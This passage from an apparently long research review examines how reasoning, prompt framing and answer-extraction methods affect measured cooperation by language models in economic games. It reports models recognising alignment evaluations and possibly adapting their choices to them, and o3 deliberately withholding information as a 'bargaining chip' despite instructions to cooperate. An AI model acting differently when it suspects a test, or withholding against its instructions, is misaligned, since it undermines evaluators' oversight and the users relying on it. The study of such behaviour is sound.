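Claude 4.5 Opus went from nearly always cooperating in one condition to never cooperating in the other, even though its weights and reasoning setting were the same in both. Any effect of reasoning on its choices depends heavily on what the prompt describes.

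The last three models have no reasoning mode. Of the fourteen models tested on the bare table, all but GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B defected in nearly every game. That fits the idea that reasoning models play the textbook strategy more consistently once they see a payoff table. The evidence is only suggestive, because the models without a reasoning mode differ from the others in much more than reasoning.

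Llama-3.2-3B probably wasn't following the payoffs, although it looks like a counterexample. In a control game where one option is best for everyone, it always chose correctly in the stories and never with the bare table. Its results across the games suggest it kept choosing the same label.

In the story about autonomous weapons, an arms race endangers people whose welfare doesn't appear in either player's payoffs. Concern for them is a reason to recommend limits. The bare table also leaves these people out, so the fall from 98 per cent to zero combines the effect of making the game obvious with the effect of removing them.

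Adding numerical payoffs to the story gives a better estimate of the first effect because the story still includes the people at risk. Across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which mutual aggression is the worst outcome for both players, the payoffs reduced the share of socially best outcomes by an average of 10.6 points. The share fell by 15 to 30 points for several models, including the GPT-5 models and Gemini 3 Flash, but hardly changed for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. It also hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which was reasoning, so reasoning doesn't make every model sensitive to the payoffs.

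A bare table does not always make models less cooperative. In Chicken, it raised the share of socially best outcomes for Grok 4.1 Fast from 54 to 92 per cent. In the stag hunt, where both players do best by taking a risk together, it raised Claude 4.5 Opus's share from 70 to 90 per cent. The models seem to have followed the payoffs more closely, and these favour selfishness in the prisoner's dilemma but not in every game.

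A model may recognize the game even when the prompt leaves out game-theoretic terms. When Cobben and colleagues asked models to classify the games, GPT-5.1 was right about 97 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 73 per cent. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests disguising both the payoffs and the options, for example by offering a choice between yellow and blue. Neutral labels won't be enough if the payoffs stay in a table, since models defected most when given Cobben and colleagues' bare tables, which had neutral labels.

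### Recognizing a test

A model may also recognize that someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An economic game can make it easy for a model to suspect a test. Li and Shirado, for instance, tell every model in the system prompt that it is "participating in a study".

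A model's suspicion that it is being tested could push its choice in either direction. It may give more than it otherwise would if it interprets the prompt as a test of its values, or keep everything if it interprets the prompt as a test of game theory, because that looks like the correct answer. Reasoning could strengthen either response, and the trace might show which interpretation the model used.

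Cobben and colleagues used another language model to search 2,666 traces and trace summaries from ten models for signs that those models had recognized a test and adapted to it. The search flagged only nine (0.34 per cent), seven of which were among the 503 traces from prisoner's dilemmas. Even if recognition had reversed the choice in all seven, the cooperation rate would have changed by about 1.4 percentage points.

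That limit applies only to recognition stated in the text, and a model may act on a suspicion it doesn't write down. The low rate also may not hold for newer models such as Mythos 5.2 or for prompts that announce a study. Nine traces are too few to show whether recognition changes choices. A direct test would keep the game the same, vary only whether the prompt mentions a study, and run each version with and without reasoning.

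### Crossing the wording with the trace

An interaction between reasoning and framing could explain why Li and Shirado's results differ from Yuan and colleagues' honesty results, but the tasks, models and norms also differed. The framing experiments described here mostly kept the reasoning condition fixed.

The missing comparison has four conditions, in which the same model makes the same choice as a game or as a story, with or without a trace. If *C* is the cooperation rate, the interaction is

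$$I = [C_{\text{game, trace}} - C_{\text{game, none}}] - [C_{\text{story, trace}} - C_{\text{story, none}}]$$

A negative value means the trace lowers cooperation more, or raises it less, in the game. These invented cooperation rates show what different results would suggest.

| Game, no trace (%) | Game, trace (%) | Story, no trace (%) | Story, trace (%) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
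| 90 | 40 | 90 | 40 | The trace lowers cooperation with either wording |
| 50 | 50 | 90 | 90 | The wording matters and the trace does not |
| 90 | 40 | 90 | 90 | The trace lowers cooperation only when the choice looks like a game |
| 60 | 40 | 80 | 95 | The trace strengthens the tendency that the wording creates |

The first pattern could still come from textbook recall if the model recognized the game in the story too. The researcher would have to check how often the model identifies the game or uses its standard argument in its traces. The story would also need to state the same numbers, and its choices would have to affect nobody outside the game. Otherwise, a difference in stakes could be mistaken for an effect of framing. Several stories would be better than one, because a single setting can strongly influence the choice by itself, as friendship did for GPT-4.

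An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference. With 100 independent runs in each of the four conditions, its standard error could be as high as 10 percentage points, giving a 95 per cent margin of about 20 points. With 400 runs per condition, the margin would be about 10. The payoffs should also be chosen so that the cooperation rate without a trace is well away from 0 and 100 per cent. If a model already defects every time it sees the game, reasoning can't lower its cooperation there any further. The measured fall could then be larger in the story even if the trace strengthened the model's preference for defecting in both the game and the story.

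## Can the way the answer is collected create the effect?

A model's choice is easy to record when its reply is just "Option B". With a reasoning trace, the reply may discuss both options for hundreds of words, put the decision in an unexpected place, or run out of tokens before stating a decision. A method for extracting the choice that works on direct answers may fail on reasoned ones, and the errors can look like a change in behaviour.

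### Matching strings and using a second model

The simplest way to collect the answer is with a program that searches the reply for a fixed string, such as "Option A". A reply that includes reasoning usually names both options, so the program needs another rule, such as taking the last one named. If a model wrote "I choose Option B, although Option A would help the group", that rule would wrongly record cooperation.

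*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports an error in how ratings were collected. A program took the last number in each reply as the model's rating, but Grok 4.3 sometimes gave its rating first and then explained it, so the program recorded a number from the explanation. This happened in 25 of 2,400 trials. Fourteen of the wrong numbers were within the permitted range, so a check for impossible values would have missed them. The error rate was only about 1 per cent, but an audit found systematic errors in just one of the main models, and an error that affects only some models can become a confound.

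A second language model can read replies that are too varied for string matching, but its accuracy needs checking. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, labelled replies to survey questions by hand and tested several automated methods against those labels. String matching was right 55 per cent of the time. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was right 35 per cent of the time without examples, 72 per cent with four examples, and 99 per cent after fine-tuning on about 1,000 labelled replies. Stronger models may not need fine-tuning. *LogicSkills* (2026) reports 98 to 99 per cent accuracy for its model reader, based on a sample of 100 replies to logic problems.

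Could misreadings by GPT-4o, which read the longer replies for Li and Shirado, have caused the difference between its own cooperation rate and o1's? If the true cooperation rate is *c* and the reader swaps the choice in a share *e* of replies, the recorded rate is

$$c\,(1-e) + (1-c)\,e$$

Such errors pull the recorded rate towards 50 per cent. GPT-4o would have had to swap the choice in about 83 per cent of replies to turn a true contribution rate of 96 per cent into the 20 per cent recorded for o1 in the public goods game. If its only error was to record contributing as keeping, it would have had to do so in 79 per cent of the replies in which o1 contributed. Neither error rate is believable, but a rate of about 6 per cent would be enough to produce Claude's fall from 99 to 93 per cent in the same game.

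### Labels and order

Option labels can bias choices, as can the order of the options. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma and public goods game, Option A was always the cooperative choice. It was also the punishing choice in the two games where the model could give up points to take points away from someone. So if reasoning weakened a preference for the label "Option A", cooperation and punishment would both fall without any change in how the models weigh points.

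Some models favour particular letters. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes a bias towards the letter A that remained when the researchers switched the order of the options. Using other letters isn't enough to remove such biases. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested models in a game with neutral labels such as W and Z. When Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning answered without reasoning, it chose an action 48 percentage points more often if the action was labelled Z than if it was labelled W.

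In an invented example, half of a model's direct answers go to Option A whatever the payoffs, and the model cooperates in 40 per cent of the rest. With a reasoning trace, only a tenth of its answers follow the label, and it still cooperates in 40 per cent of the rest. If cooperating is Option A, the cooperation rate is 70 per cent without a trace and 46 per cent with one, so reasoning seems to make the model less cooperative. If cooperating is Option B, the rates are 20 and 36 per cent, so reasoning seems to make it more cooperative. Averaging the two arrangements gives 45 per cent without a trace and 41 per cent with one. This removes most of the false effect but not all of it, because answers that follow a label pull the average towards 50 per cent.

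A preference for Option A may have exaggerated some of the drops in cooperation that Li and Shirado found, but it can't account for the whole pattern. The dictator game has no lettered options, and every reasoning version still gave less in it than its non-reasoning counterpart. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with thinking also chose Option A in all 100 trials of the game in which they could punish on behalf of a third person.

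Other studies vary in how well they control for this. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always lists A before B and acknowledges that the effect of this order is unresolved. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* draws one of six neutral letter pairs for each trial and randomizes the order in every round. Foster used 12 versions of each prompt, so that every letter stood for each action equally often and appeared in each position equally often.

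The way the answer is collected can also reverse an order effect. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini leaned towards the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its answer freely, but towards the last option by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no. If a study uses free text in the reasoning arm and a forced choice in the other, order effects may therefore add up instead of cancelling out when the two arms are compared.

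### Requiring a format

Asking for JSON makes the choice easier to extract, but the order of the fields can determine whether the model reasons before choosing. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) uses a social dilemma in which the required format puts a "choice" field before a "reasoning" field. A model writes from left to right, so its choice can't depend on an explanation it hasn't written yet. Unless the model has already reasoned in a hidden block, the explanation is a justification written after the choice. Li and Shirado use the opposite order, with the reasoning field first.

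*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that strict formats could impair reasoning while improving accuracy on classification tasks, and that parsing errors weren't the main cause. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) investigated why, using 100 hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o solved about 56 per cent when it could reason in ordinary text, but only 17 per cent when it had to return only the answer in JSON. Adding a field for reasoning raised this to 59 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 did equally well with all three formats, perhaps because it worked out the answer before it started the JSON. So the same format can stop one model from reasoning and leave another unaffected.

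A much longer JSON format reduced Haiku's accuracy from 88.7 to 52.5 per cent. But 49 per cent of its replies had hit the limit of 2,048 tokens, and raising the limit to 8,192 brought accuracy back to 84 per cent. Most of the apparent harm to Haiku's reasoning therefore came from truncated replies. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even though none of its replies hit the limit, so something other than truncation lowered its accuracy.

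Fan initially found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected by the long format, scoring 93 per cent. Later repetitions gave 60 and 63 per cent, while its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes this to a change in the provider's service. Whatever the cause, a 30-point change between runs could be mistaken for a difference between the arms of an experiment if they are tested at different times.

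Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy comes from asking for a format or enforcing it. To enforce a format, a program blocks every next token that would break it. *The Format Tax* (2026) attributes most of the loss to the request. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes it mainly to enforcement, which lowered accuracy by 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.2 for Qwen3-8B. The findings may differ partly because the two studies tested different models and tasks.

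The comparison may be unfair even if both arms use the same format. *The Format Tax* also reports that extended thinking recovers most of the lost accuracy, since the model can reason freely before it has to follow the format. A required format could therefore impair a model more with thinking off than with thinking on. These studies measured accuracy on problems with correct answers, so they don't show whether the impaired model would give more or less in an economic game.

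### Reading the most probable letter

A researcher can also skip the written reply and look at the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" as its next token. This avoids parsing and gives an exact probability without repeated trials. Yuan and colleagues used this method in their honesty dilemmas. The method assumes that the more probable letter at that point is the answer the model would have written.

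In some older models, the most probable first-token answer letter often differed from the answer the model wrote. When Wang and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model survey questions with a loosely worded instruction, the two differed 66 per cent of the time. The model might have started with "Sure", for example, or declined to answer. The mismatch was only 13 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version. Examples in the prompt also affected the most probable letter. After an example that ended in "Answer: C", the larger model's most probable letter was C about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent under an instruction to start with a single letter. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were generally more accurate than first-token choices.

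A more recent study shows that changing the readout can also change whether the model reasons. Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, had models predict shoppers' behaviour, such as whether they would redeem a coupon. In one condition, they read the probability of "YES" directly. In the other, the model first wrote a few sentences of reasoning, and they then closed the reasoning block and read the same probability after the same cue. The direct readout ranked shoppers more accurately in 12 of 13 comparisons. Its advantage was largest in models with further training on shopping data, and in one comparison the base model without that training did better with the reasoning. Because the final cue was identical, the difference came from the reasoning step and not from an error in reading the answer. A study that reads probabilities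 in one arm and written answers in the other would mix the effect of reasoning with errors in reading the answer.

Researchers can't always use the same probability readout in both arms. *MORABLES* (2025) notes that probabilities were available for GPT-4o but not for several other models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. A study comparing GPT-4o with one of those models would have to use written answers for both, or accept that the readout changes along with the model.

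### Asking before the reasoning has ended

The clearest evidence that a readout can distort the measured effect of reasoning comes from Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*. They tested six open reasoning models with 4 to 14 billion parameters in a bidding task that has a correct answer. The model learns how much an item is worth to it, *v*, and sees five or seven possible bids, *b*, each with an estimated probability of winning, *p(b)*. It has to choose the bid with the highest expected profit:

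$$p(b)\,(v-b)$$

For example, suppose the item is worth $100. A bid of $60 with a 50 per cent chance of winning has an expected profit of $20, and a bid of $80 with an 85 per cent chance has an expected profit of $17, so the model should bid $60.

Khaleti and colleagues built 216 scenarios from eBay closing prices and another 216 from AuctionNet, a simulated advertising market. They presented each scenario with the options in three random orders, which gave 648 decisions per model in each market. To control the amount of reasoning, they made each model write exactly 0, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 768 tokens. They then added a request for the answer and took the most probable option letter as the model's choice.

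Their standard was a calculator that always picks the bid with the highest estimated profit. They scored each bid on separate auction data, as a share of the best profit available from the menu. On eBay, the calculator averaged 0.981. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, scored 0.718 without reasoning and 0.829 after 768 tokens. It therefore recovered 42 per cent of the calculator's lead:

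$$\frac{0.829-0.718}{0.981-0.718} \approx 0.42$$

In their original readout, the request for an answer came directly after the last reasoning token, while the reasoning block was still open. In a second version, they first added the marker that the model normally writes when it finishes reasoning. The table shows the percentage of the calculator's lead that each model recovered. The open and closed columns show results with 768 forced tokens, and the last column shows results when the model could stop at any point.

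| Model | eBay, block open | eBay, block closed | AuctionNet, block open | AuctionNet, block closed | eBay, up to 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 42 | 84 | 24 | 81 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 85 | 91 | 92 | 95 | 99 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72 | 72 | 80 | 81 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66 | 77 | 67 | 82 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72 | 86 | 83 | 94 | 100 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 65 | 70 | 73 | 76 | Not tested |

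Phi's result doubled on eBay and more than tripled on AuctionNet, although the amount of reasoning was the same. With the block open, Phi's recorded letter matched the choice stated in its trace only 57 per cent of the time. Closing the block raised this to 95 per cent. When the open-block eBay traces stated a choice, that choice was the best bid 94 per cent of the time, but the recorded letter was the best bid only 55 per cent of the time. A researcher who saw only the open-block letters would have concluded that Phi was bad at choosing, when it had usually chosen correctly.

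A likely explanation is that the model has learned to give its final answer after the marker and treats anything before it as unfinished work. But the two readouts were also worded differently. The open version asked the model to use its reasoning and select the best option, while the closed version ended in "Final answer: Option". Some of the improvement could come from the wording. Testing each wording with the block open and closed would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of closing the block.

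The limit of 768 tokens caused a different problem. When the Qwen and DeepSeek models could stop on their own, they typically used 980 to 1,390 tokens on eBay, so the forced budgets often interrupted them partway through the list of bids. In one example, Qwen3-4B had correctly ranked option A first but was still working on option E when the tokens ran out. The recorded answer was C, the highest bid. Without the forced limit, it finished the list and chose A.

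Asking for more careful work could make this worse. When Khaleti and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to end by listing every option's expected profit, its recovery at 768 tokens fell from 66 to 44 per cent, largely because the longer lists did not fit. When the model could stop on its own within 1,024 tokens, the same instruction still lowered recovery from 87 to 73 per cent.

### When the answer departs from the trace

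Some errors remained after these problems were fixed. Khaleti and colleagues used a program to find the profits written in each trace and sort the wrong answers by cause. Some traces never reached the best bid, and others contained an arithmetic error. In the remaining cases, which they call "passing over the best option", the model evaluated every bid in the trace and ranked the best one first, but answered with another.

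With the block open, passing over accounted for 82 per cent of Phi's remaining gap to the calculator on eBay. Closing the block reduced that to 62 per cent of a much smaller gap, so the loss from passing over fell from about 48 per cent of the calculator's lead to about 10 per cent. Most of what looked like poor decisions by Phi was therefore a readout error. For IBM's Granite model, by contrast, passing over accounted for 61 per cent of the gap with the block open, 58 per cent with it closed, and 55 per cent when the model stopped by itself. Granite's recorded letter also usually matched its stated choice, so it seems to have made the wrong decision despite having the right numbers.

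When the models answered wrongly, they also chose the highest bid disproportionately often. For the Qwen and DeepSeek models on eBay, it made up 40 to 48 per cent of wrong answers, compared with the 18 per cent or so expected if they had picked wrong bids at random. The options were in random order, so Khaleti and colleagues could show that the size of the bid, not its position, explained the pattern. The pattern persisted with the block closed. At 768 tokens, with the block open, the six models' wrong answers cost bidders between 7 and 17 per cent of the profit the calculator would have earned.

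Comparing the trace with the answer caught many of these errors. A program flagged every decision in which the profits written in the trace favoured a different bid, and the calculator's bid replaced the model's. This raised the share of the calculator's lead recovered on eBay from 42–85 per cent to 84–100 per cent. The improvement depends on a calculator to supply the right bid. Researchers studying economic games have no such standard, but they could still flag replies whose recorded choice differs from the one stated in the trace.

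The prompt in this study defined the profit and asked for a bid, so a less profitable choice was a mistake, not generosity. The results show how measurement can distort choices, but not how models weigh profit against norms. In a public goods game, an open-block readout could record a contribution even though the trace ended with a decision to keep the points, or the reverse. Such errors would occur only in the arm with a reasoning block. They matter mainly for experiments that interrupt open models. Li and Shirado let the models finish their replies, so this problem is unlikely to explain their results.

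### Missing answers

Some replies yield no choice because the model refuses, breaks the format or runs out of tokens. Excluding these replies can create a false effect, as can excluding people who miss the deadline in a time-pressure experiment.

Reasoning can make a reply more likely to be lost from the data. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), models played economic games with a limit of 20 characters per reply. The researchers excluded replies that broke the format, for example by starting with free-form reasoning. This rule removes some of the replies in which the model started to reason, but the effect is probably small because only 3.2 per cent of replies broke the format.

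Long traces can also run into a token limit. *ATLAS* (2025) reports that one model lost more than 8 per cent of its answers this way on difficult science questions, and another more than 10 per cent. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, truncated thinking gave a Qwen model an accuracy of 27.2 per cent, which the researchers recognized as impossible. An economic game has no correct answers, so a cooperation rate of 27.2 per cent would not look suspicious.

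Foster's experiment shows that the number of replies lost to a token limit can depend on the payoffs. In the game, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Foster set one of the prizes at two, four or eight times the base amount. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, Qwen3.8 27B failed to finish 285 of 3,024 replies. Nearly all of these came from the conditions with the two larger prizes, where about 14 per cent of replies were unfinished. After Foster doubled the limit, only 7 of 8,648 replies were too long.

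Dropping replies that run out of tokens can make reasoning appear to reduce cooperation. In an invented example, a model would cooperate in 60 of 100 trials with or without reasoning. With reasoning, 20 replies run out of tokens, and all 20 would have ended in cooperation because the model takes longer when it weighs the other players' interests. Dropping them leaves 40 cooperative replies out of 80, so the measured cooperation rate with reasoning is 50% instead of 60%.

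| | Replies recorded | Cooperative replies | Cooperation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| With reasoning, all replies | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| With reasoning, after dropping 20 | 80 | 40 | 50 |

Reasoning now appears to lower cooperation by 10 points, although it changed none of the choices. If the 20 missing replies had all been defections, the recorded cooperation rate would have been 75 per cent, and reasoning would have appeared to raise cooperation.

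Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes dictator, ultimatum and public goods games in which the researchers collected responses until they had 100 valid ones for each decision. If the researcher in the example collected replies until 100 were complete, about 50 would be cooperative, because the additional replies would come from the same selected group. The final count also wouldn't show how many replies the researcher had lost.

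The worst-case calculation for GPT-4o's rejected step lists also works here. If a share *m* of replies is missing and the cooperation rate among the rest is *r*, the true rate must be between

$$(1-m)\,r \quad\text{and}\quad (1-m)\,r + m$$

In the example, that range is 40 to 60 per cent, which includes the rate without reasoning, so the researcher couldn't conclude that reasoning had changed anything.

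Refusals need separate treatment, because the model may be rejecting the choice itself. Wang and colleagues found that the smallest Llama 2 chat model refused every question about moral scenarios in a standard knowledge test. Taking the most probable letter as the answer would still have recorded a response to each question, while using the written reply would have recorded none. If a model refuses to choose between keeping money and helping others, the first method records a choice the model didn't make, and the second yields no data for that trial. Neither method shows what the model would have done if it had agreed to choose.

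## Do a selfish choice and its stated reasons show a motive?

A correctly recorded choice doesn't show why the model made it. A model that keeps its points may care only about its own total. It may instead expect the other players to keep theirs, or it may have misread the rules. It may also have already had a slight tendency to keep points, which it now follows more consistently. Researchers can test these explanations because they predict different choices in other situations.

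### What the model expects of others

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares only about points keeps them whatever it expects its partner to do. But a player who is willing to give to a partner who also gives, and doesn't want to be exploited, will keep its points if it expects its partner to keep. If reasoning makes such a model more pessimistic about its partner, it will cooperate less even though it values points the same as before.

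One remedy is to tell the model what the other players contribute, so that its choice doesn't depend on what it expects them to do. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gives Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models the other players' average contribution and then asks for their own. A model that gives nothing whatever the average is behaves like a player who wants only points. A model that gives more when the average is higher looks like a conditional cooperator, but so would one that merely copies the number in the prompt.

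Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, changed expectations more indirectly. They gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and a score from 0 to 100 per cent for the other player's similarity to the model, with ten trials per setting. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at a score of 0, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100.

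A purely selfish player could make that switch. With Li and Shirado's payoffs, suppose the partner makes the same choice as the model with probability *m* and otherwise keeps, which is the most common assumption in the models' traces. If the model gives, it expects 200*m* points. If it keeps, the partner keeps too and the model ends with 100, so giving is better whenever *m* is above ½. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since the model's choice doesn't cause its partner's, but many of the traces contain it. They often mention the model's own payoff and rarely the welfare of both players.

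The same concern for points can produce defection or cooperation, depending on what a model believes about its partner. The evidence is imperfect, because some models also cooperated when they were told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. For them, the mention of similarity may have worked partly as a framing cue.

### Misread rules

A model can also cooperate because it miscalculates its payoff. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, a player who contributes 100 points gets 50 back from that contribution. A self-interested model that overlooked the split would expect 200 back, and so would contribute. If writing out the steps corrected this error, cooperation would fall without any change in motive.

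Economists have had the same argument about people. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites both "Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games" and "Prosocial preferences do not explain human cooperation in public goods games". A researcher can ask a language model what payoff each combination of choices gives, preferably in a separate conversation, because a model that has just calculated the payoffs may choose differently.

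### Games that separate generosity from strategy

The dictator game tests generosity with the fewest confounds because the partner makes no decision for the model to predict and the arithmetic is hard to get wrong. Every reasoning version in Li and Shirado's study gave less in this game than its non-reasoning counterpart, and pessimism about the partner's choice can't explain the difference. But a model could give to get a later return.

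*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* varied whether models could expect their choices to affect their reputation. Models divided work and credits between themselves and another model, and paid 10 credits a round to keep running. In one condition, nobody would tell the other model about the decision. In another, future partners would see a record of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 gave up more of their preferred tasks when their actions were public, so the researchers attribute part of their cooperation to reputation. Claude Fable 5.1 was highly cooperative in both conditions and changed little, which fits concern for the other model better than concern for its own future.

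Comparing the dictator game with the ultimatum game also separates strategy from generosity. A generous player has a reason to give in both games, but a selfish player has one only in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. If a model gives 20 per cent as dictator and offers 35 per cent in the ultimatum game, the extra 15 points are probably there to avoid rejection.

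Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, made this comparison for ten models. They used stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees and asked each model 3,000 times across the two games. Only five of the ten generally offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. The averages below leave out the largest stake. The instructions came from a 2011 experiment in which people offered 19 per cent.

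| Model | Average ultimatum offer (% of stake) | Offered more than as dictator? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38 | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28 | Yes, except at the largest stake |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | No |
| GPT-4o | 34 | No |
| GPT-4 | 23 | No |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6 | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | No |

The size of an offer is weak evidence of why a model made it. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 are at opposite ends of the range, yet both offered more when the other player could refuse. R1 gave almost nothing as dictator, and in its ultimatum traces it considers how little it can offer without being turned down. One would expect this pattern from a player who wants points and worries about rejection.

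The other five models gave more as dictators than they offered in the ultimatum game. This is odd, because neither selfishness nor generosity gives a player a reason to offer less when the other side can refuse. Polachek and colleagues interpret it as a failure of strategic reasoning, but the prompts may have contributed. Both told the model that the lowest offer would earn it the most money, and the ultimatum prompt added a long explanation of why a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount. A model that followed this explanation would make lower offers in the ultimatum game. Both prompts also told the model to respond as if it were human, so some of the answers may be guesses about what people do.

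### Keeping and withholding when it doesn't pay

In one of Li and Shirado's experiments, groups of four played the public goods game for ten rounds, with 100 runs for each mix of GPT-4o and o1. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. One might expect o1 to end up with more if it kept its points because it wanted more of them.

These totals only make sense as gains on top of the points players received each round, because four players who kept everything would already have 4,000 points after ten rounds. If everyone always contributed, the group would gain another 4,000. The GPT-4o groups made about 98 per cent of that possible gain and the o1 groups about 19 per cent. Including the points received each round, each GPT-4o player finished with about 1,983 points and each o1 player with 1,185.

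So o1's payoff-seeking choices left it with a lower payoff, but that doesn't rule out earning points as its motive. If the other three players keep, a player who contributes loses 50 points that round and can gain only if the others follow its example later. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o in the early rounds, before GPT-4o's cooperation declined. A player who wanted points but gave little thought to later rounds would have produced much the same results.

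*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents lost nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, which were spread among the agents. An agent could send a piece for free and still keep it. The prompt told every agent to maximize the group's total revenue and to cooperate. A simple program that requested, sent and submitted everything as soon as possible completed 204 tasks.

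To find out where models fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system made the requests and the models decided whether to send the information. In the other, the system sent the information, so the models only had to ask for it and submit their tasks. The first three columns of figures give completed tasks as a percentage of the program's 204. The last column gives the share of the agents' "private thoughts", short notes they wrote each round, that mention withholding, leverage or putting their own tasks first.

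| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Sending automated | Thoughts about withholding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 0.1 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 39.3 |
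| GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 0.3 |

o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 Mini did very well when the system sent the information for them and badly when they had to send it themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withheld information deliberately. A direct saving can't explain this, because sending cost nothing.

The notes support their conclusion for o3, which called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip" and planned to wait for replies before sending anything. They don't support it for o3-mini. Its output fell from 50 to 17 per cent when the system took over the requests, although that change should only have made cooperation easier. It still answered 76.5 per cent of requests, but it submitted only 60.7 per cent of the tasks for which it had every piece, compared with 95.4 per cent in normal play. Failing to submit those tasks isn't withholding information, and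 the many automatic requests may simply have distracted it.

Even where a model withheld on purpose, the motive is uncertain. o3's talk of bargaining suggests that it expected to trade, so it may have withheld pieces to gain indirectly. The prompt also displayed every agent's revenue, so a model may have tried to earn more than the others. When Yadav and colleagues hid the revenue, o3's output rose by 22 per cent and GPT-5 Mini's by 49 per cent, but they also hid the agents' earlier thoughts and public messages, so hiding the revenue may not have caused the increases. Paying agents $1,000 for each piece they sent, a tenth of the value of a task, nearly tripled o3's output.

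### A weak preference, followed more consistently

Language models choose partly at random, so a cooperation rate reflects both what a model prefers and how reliably it acts on that preference. A standard formula separates the two. Let *d* be how much more the model values keeping than giving, and *k* how consistently it follows that preference. The probability that it keeps is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-kd}}$$

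With *d* = 0.5 and *k* = 1, the model keeps 62 per cent of the time. If *k* rises to 4 and *d* stays the same, it keeps 88 per cent of the time. Cooperation falls from 38 to 12 per cent, although the model's preference between points and generosity hasn't changed.

This can account for some of the published falls but not others. Raising *k* makes a model choose the option it already favours more often, so on its own it can't turn a majority of givers into a majority of keepers. Greater consistency could explain all of the fall in contributions from 23 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 to zero for R1. It could explain GPT-4o's fall from 96 to 33 per cent only if something unrelated to points, such as a bias towards the first option, had kept the model giving. Suppose such a bias subtracts 1 from *kd* in the formula, with *d* again at 0.5. Raising *k* from 1 to 4 then reduces giving from 62 to 27 per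 cent, because the preference for points now outweighs the bias.

Researchers can separate *k* from *d* by varying the payoffs. A single game isn't enough, because only the product of *k* and *d* affects the choice. Suppose giving always lowers the model's payoff by 100 points, and the researcher changes how much the partner gains. If the model gives half the time when the partner gains 250, it values the partner's points at 0.4 of its own. A more consistent model would switch from keeping to giving more sharply around 250. A model that valued the partner's points less would switch at a higher gain, such as 500.

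Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated these quantities separately for investment choices. Each model chose between two portfolios with different expected returns and risks. Four small open models made these choices with and without an instruction to explain their reasoning first. In the table, consistency corresponds to *k*, risk aversion is how much return the model gives up to avoid risk, and a positive position bias means the model favours the first option.

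| Model | Consistency, without → with reasoning | Risk aversion, without → with | Position bias, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
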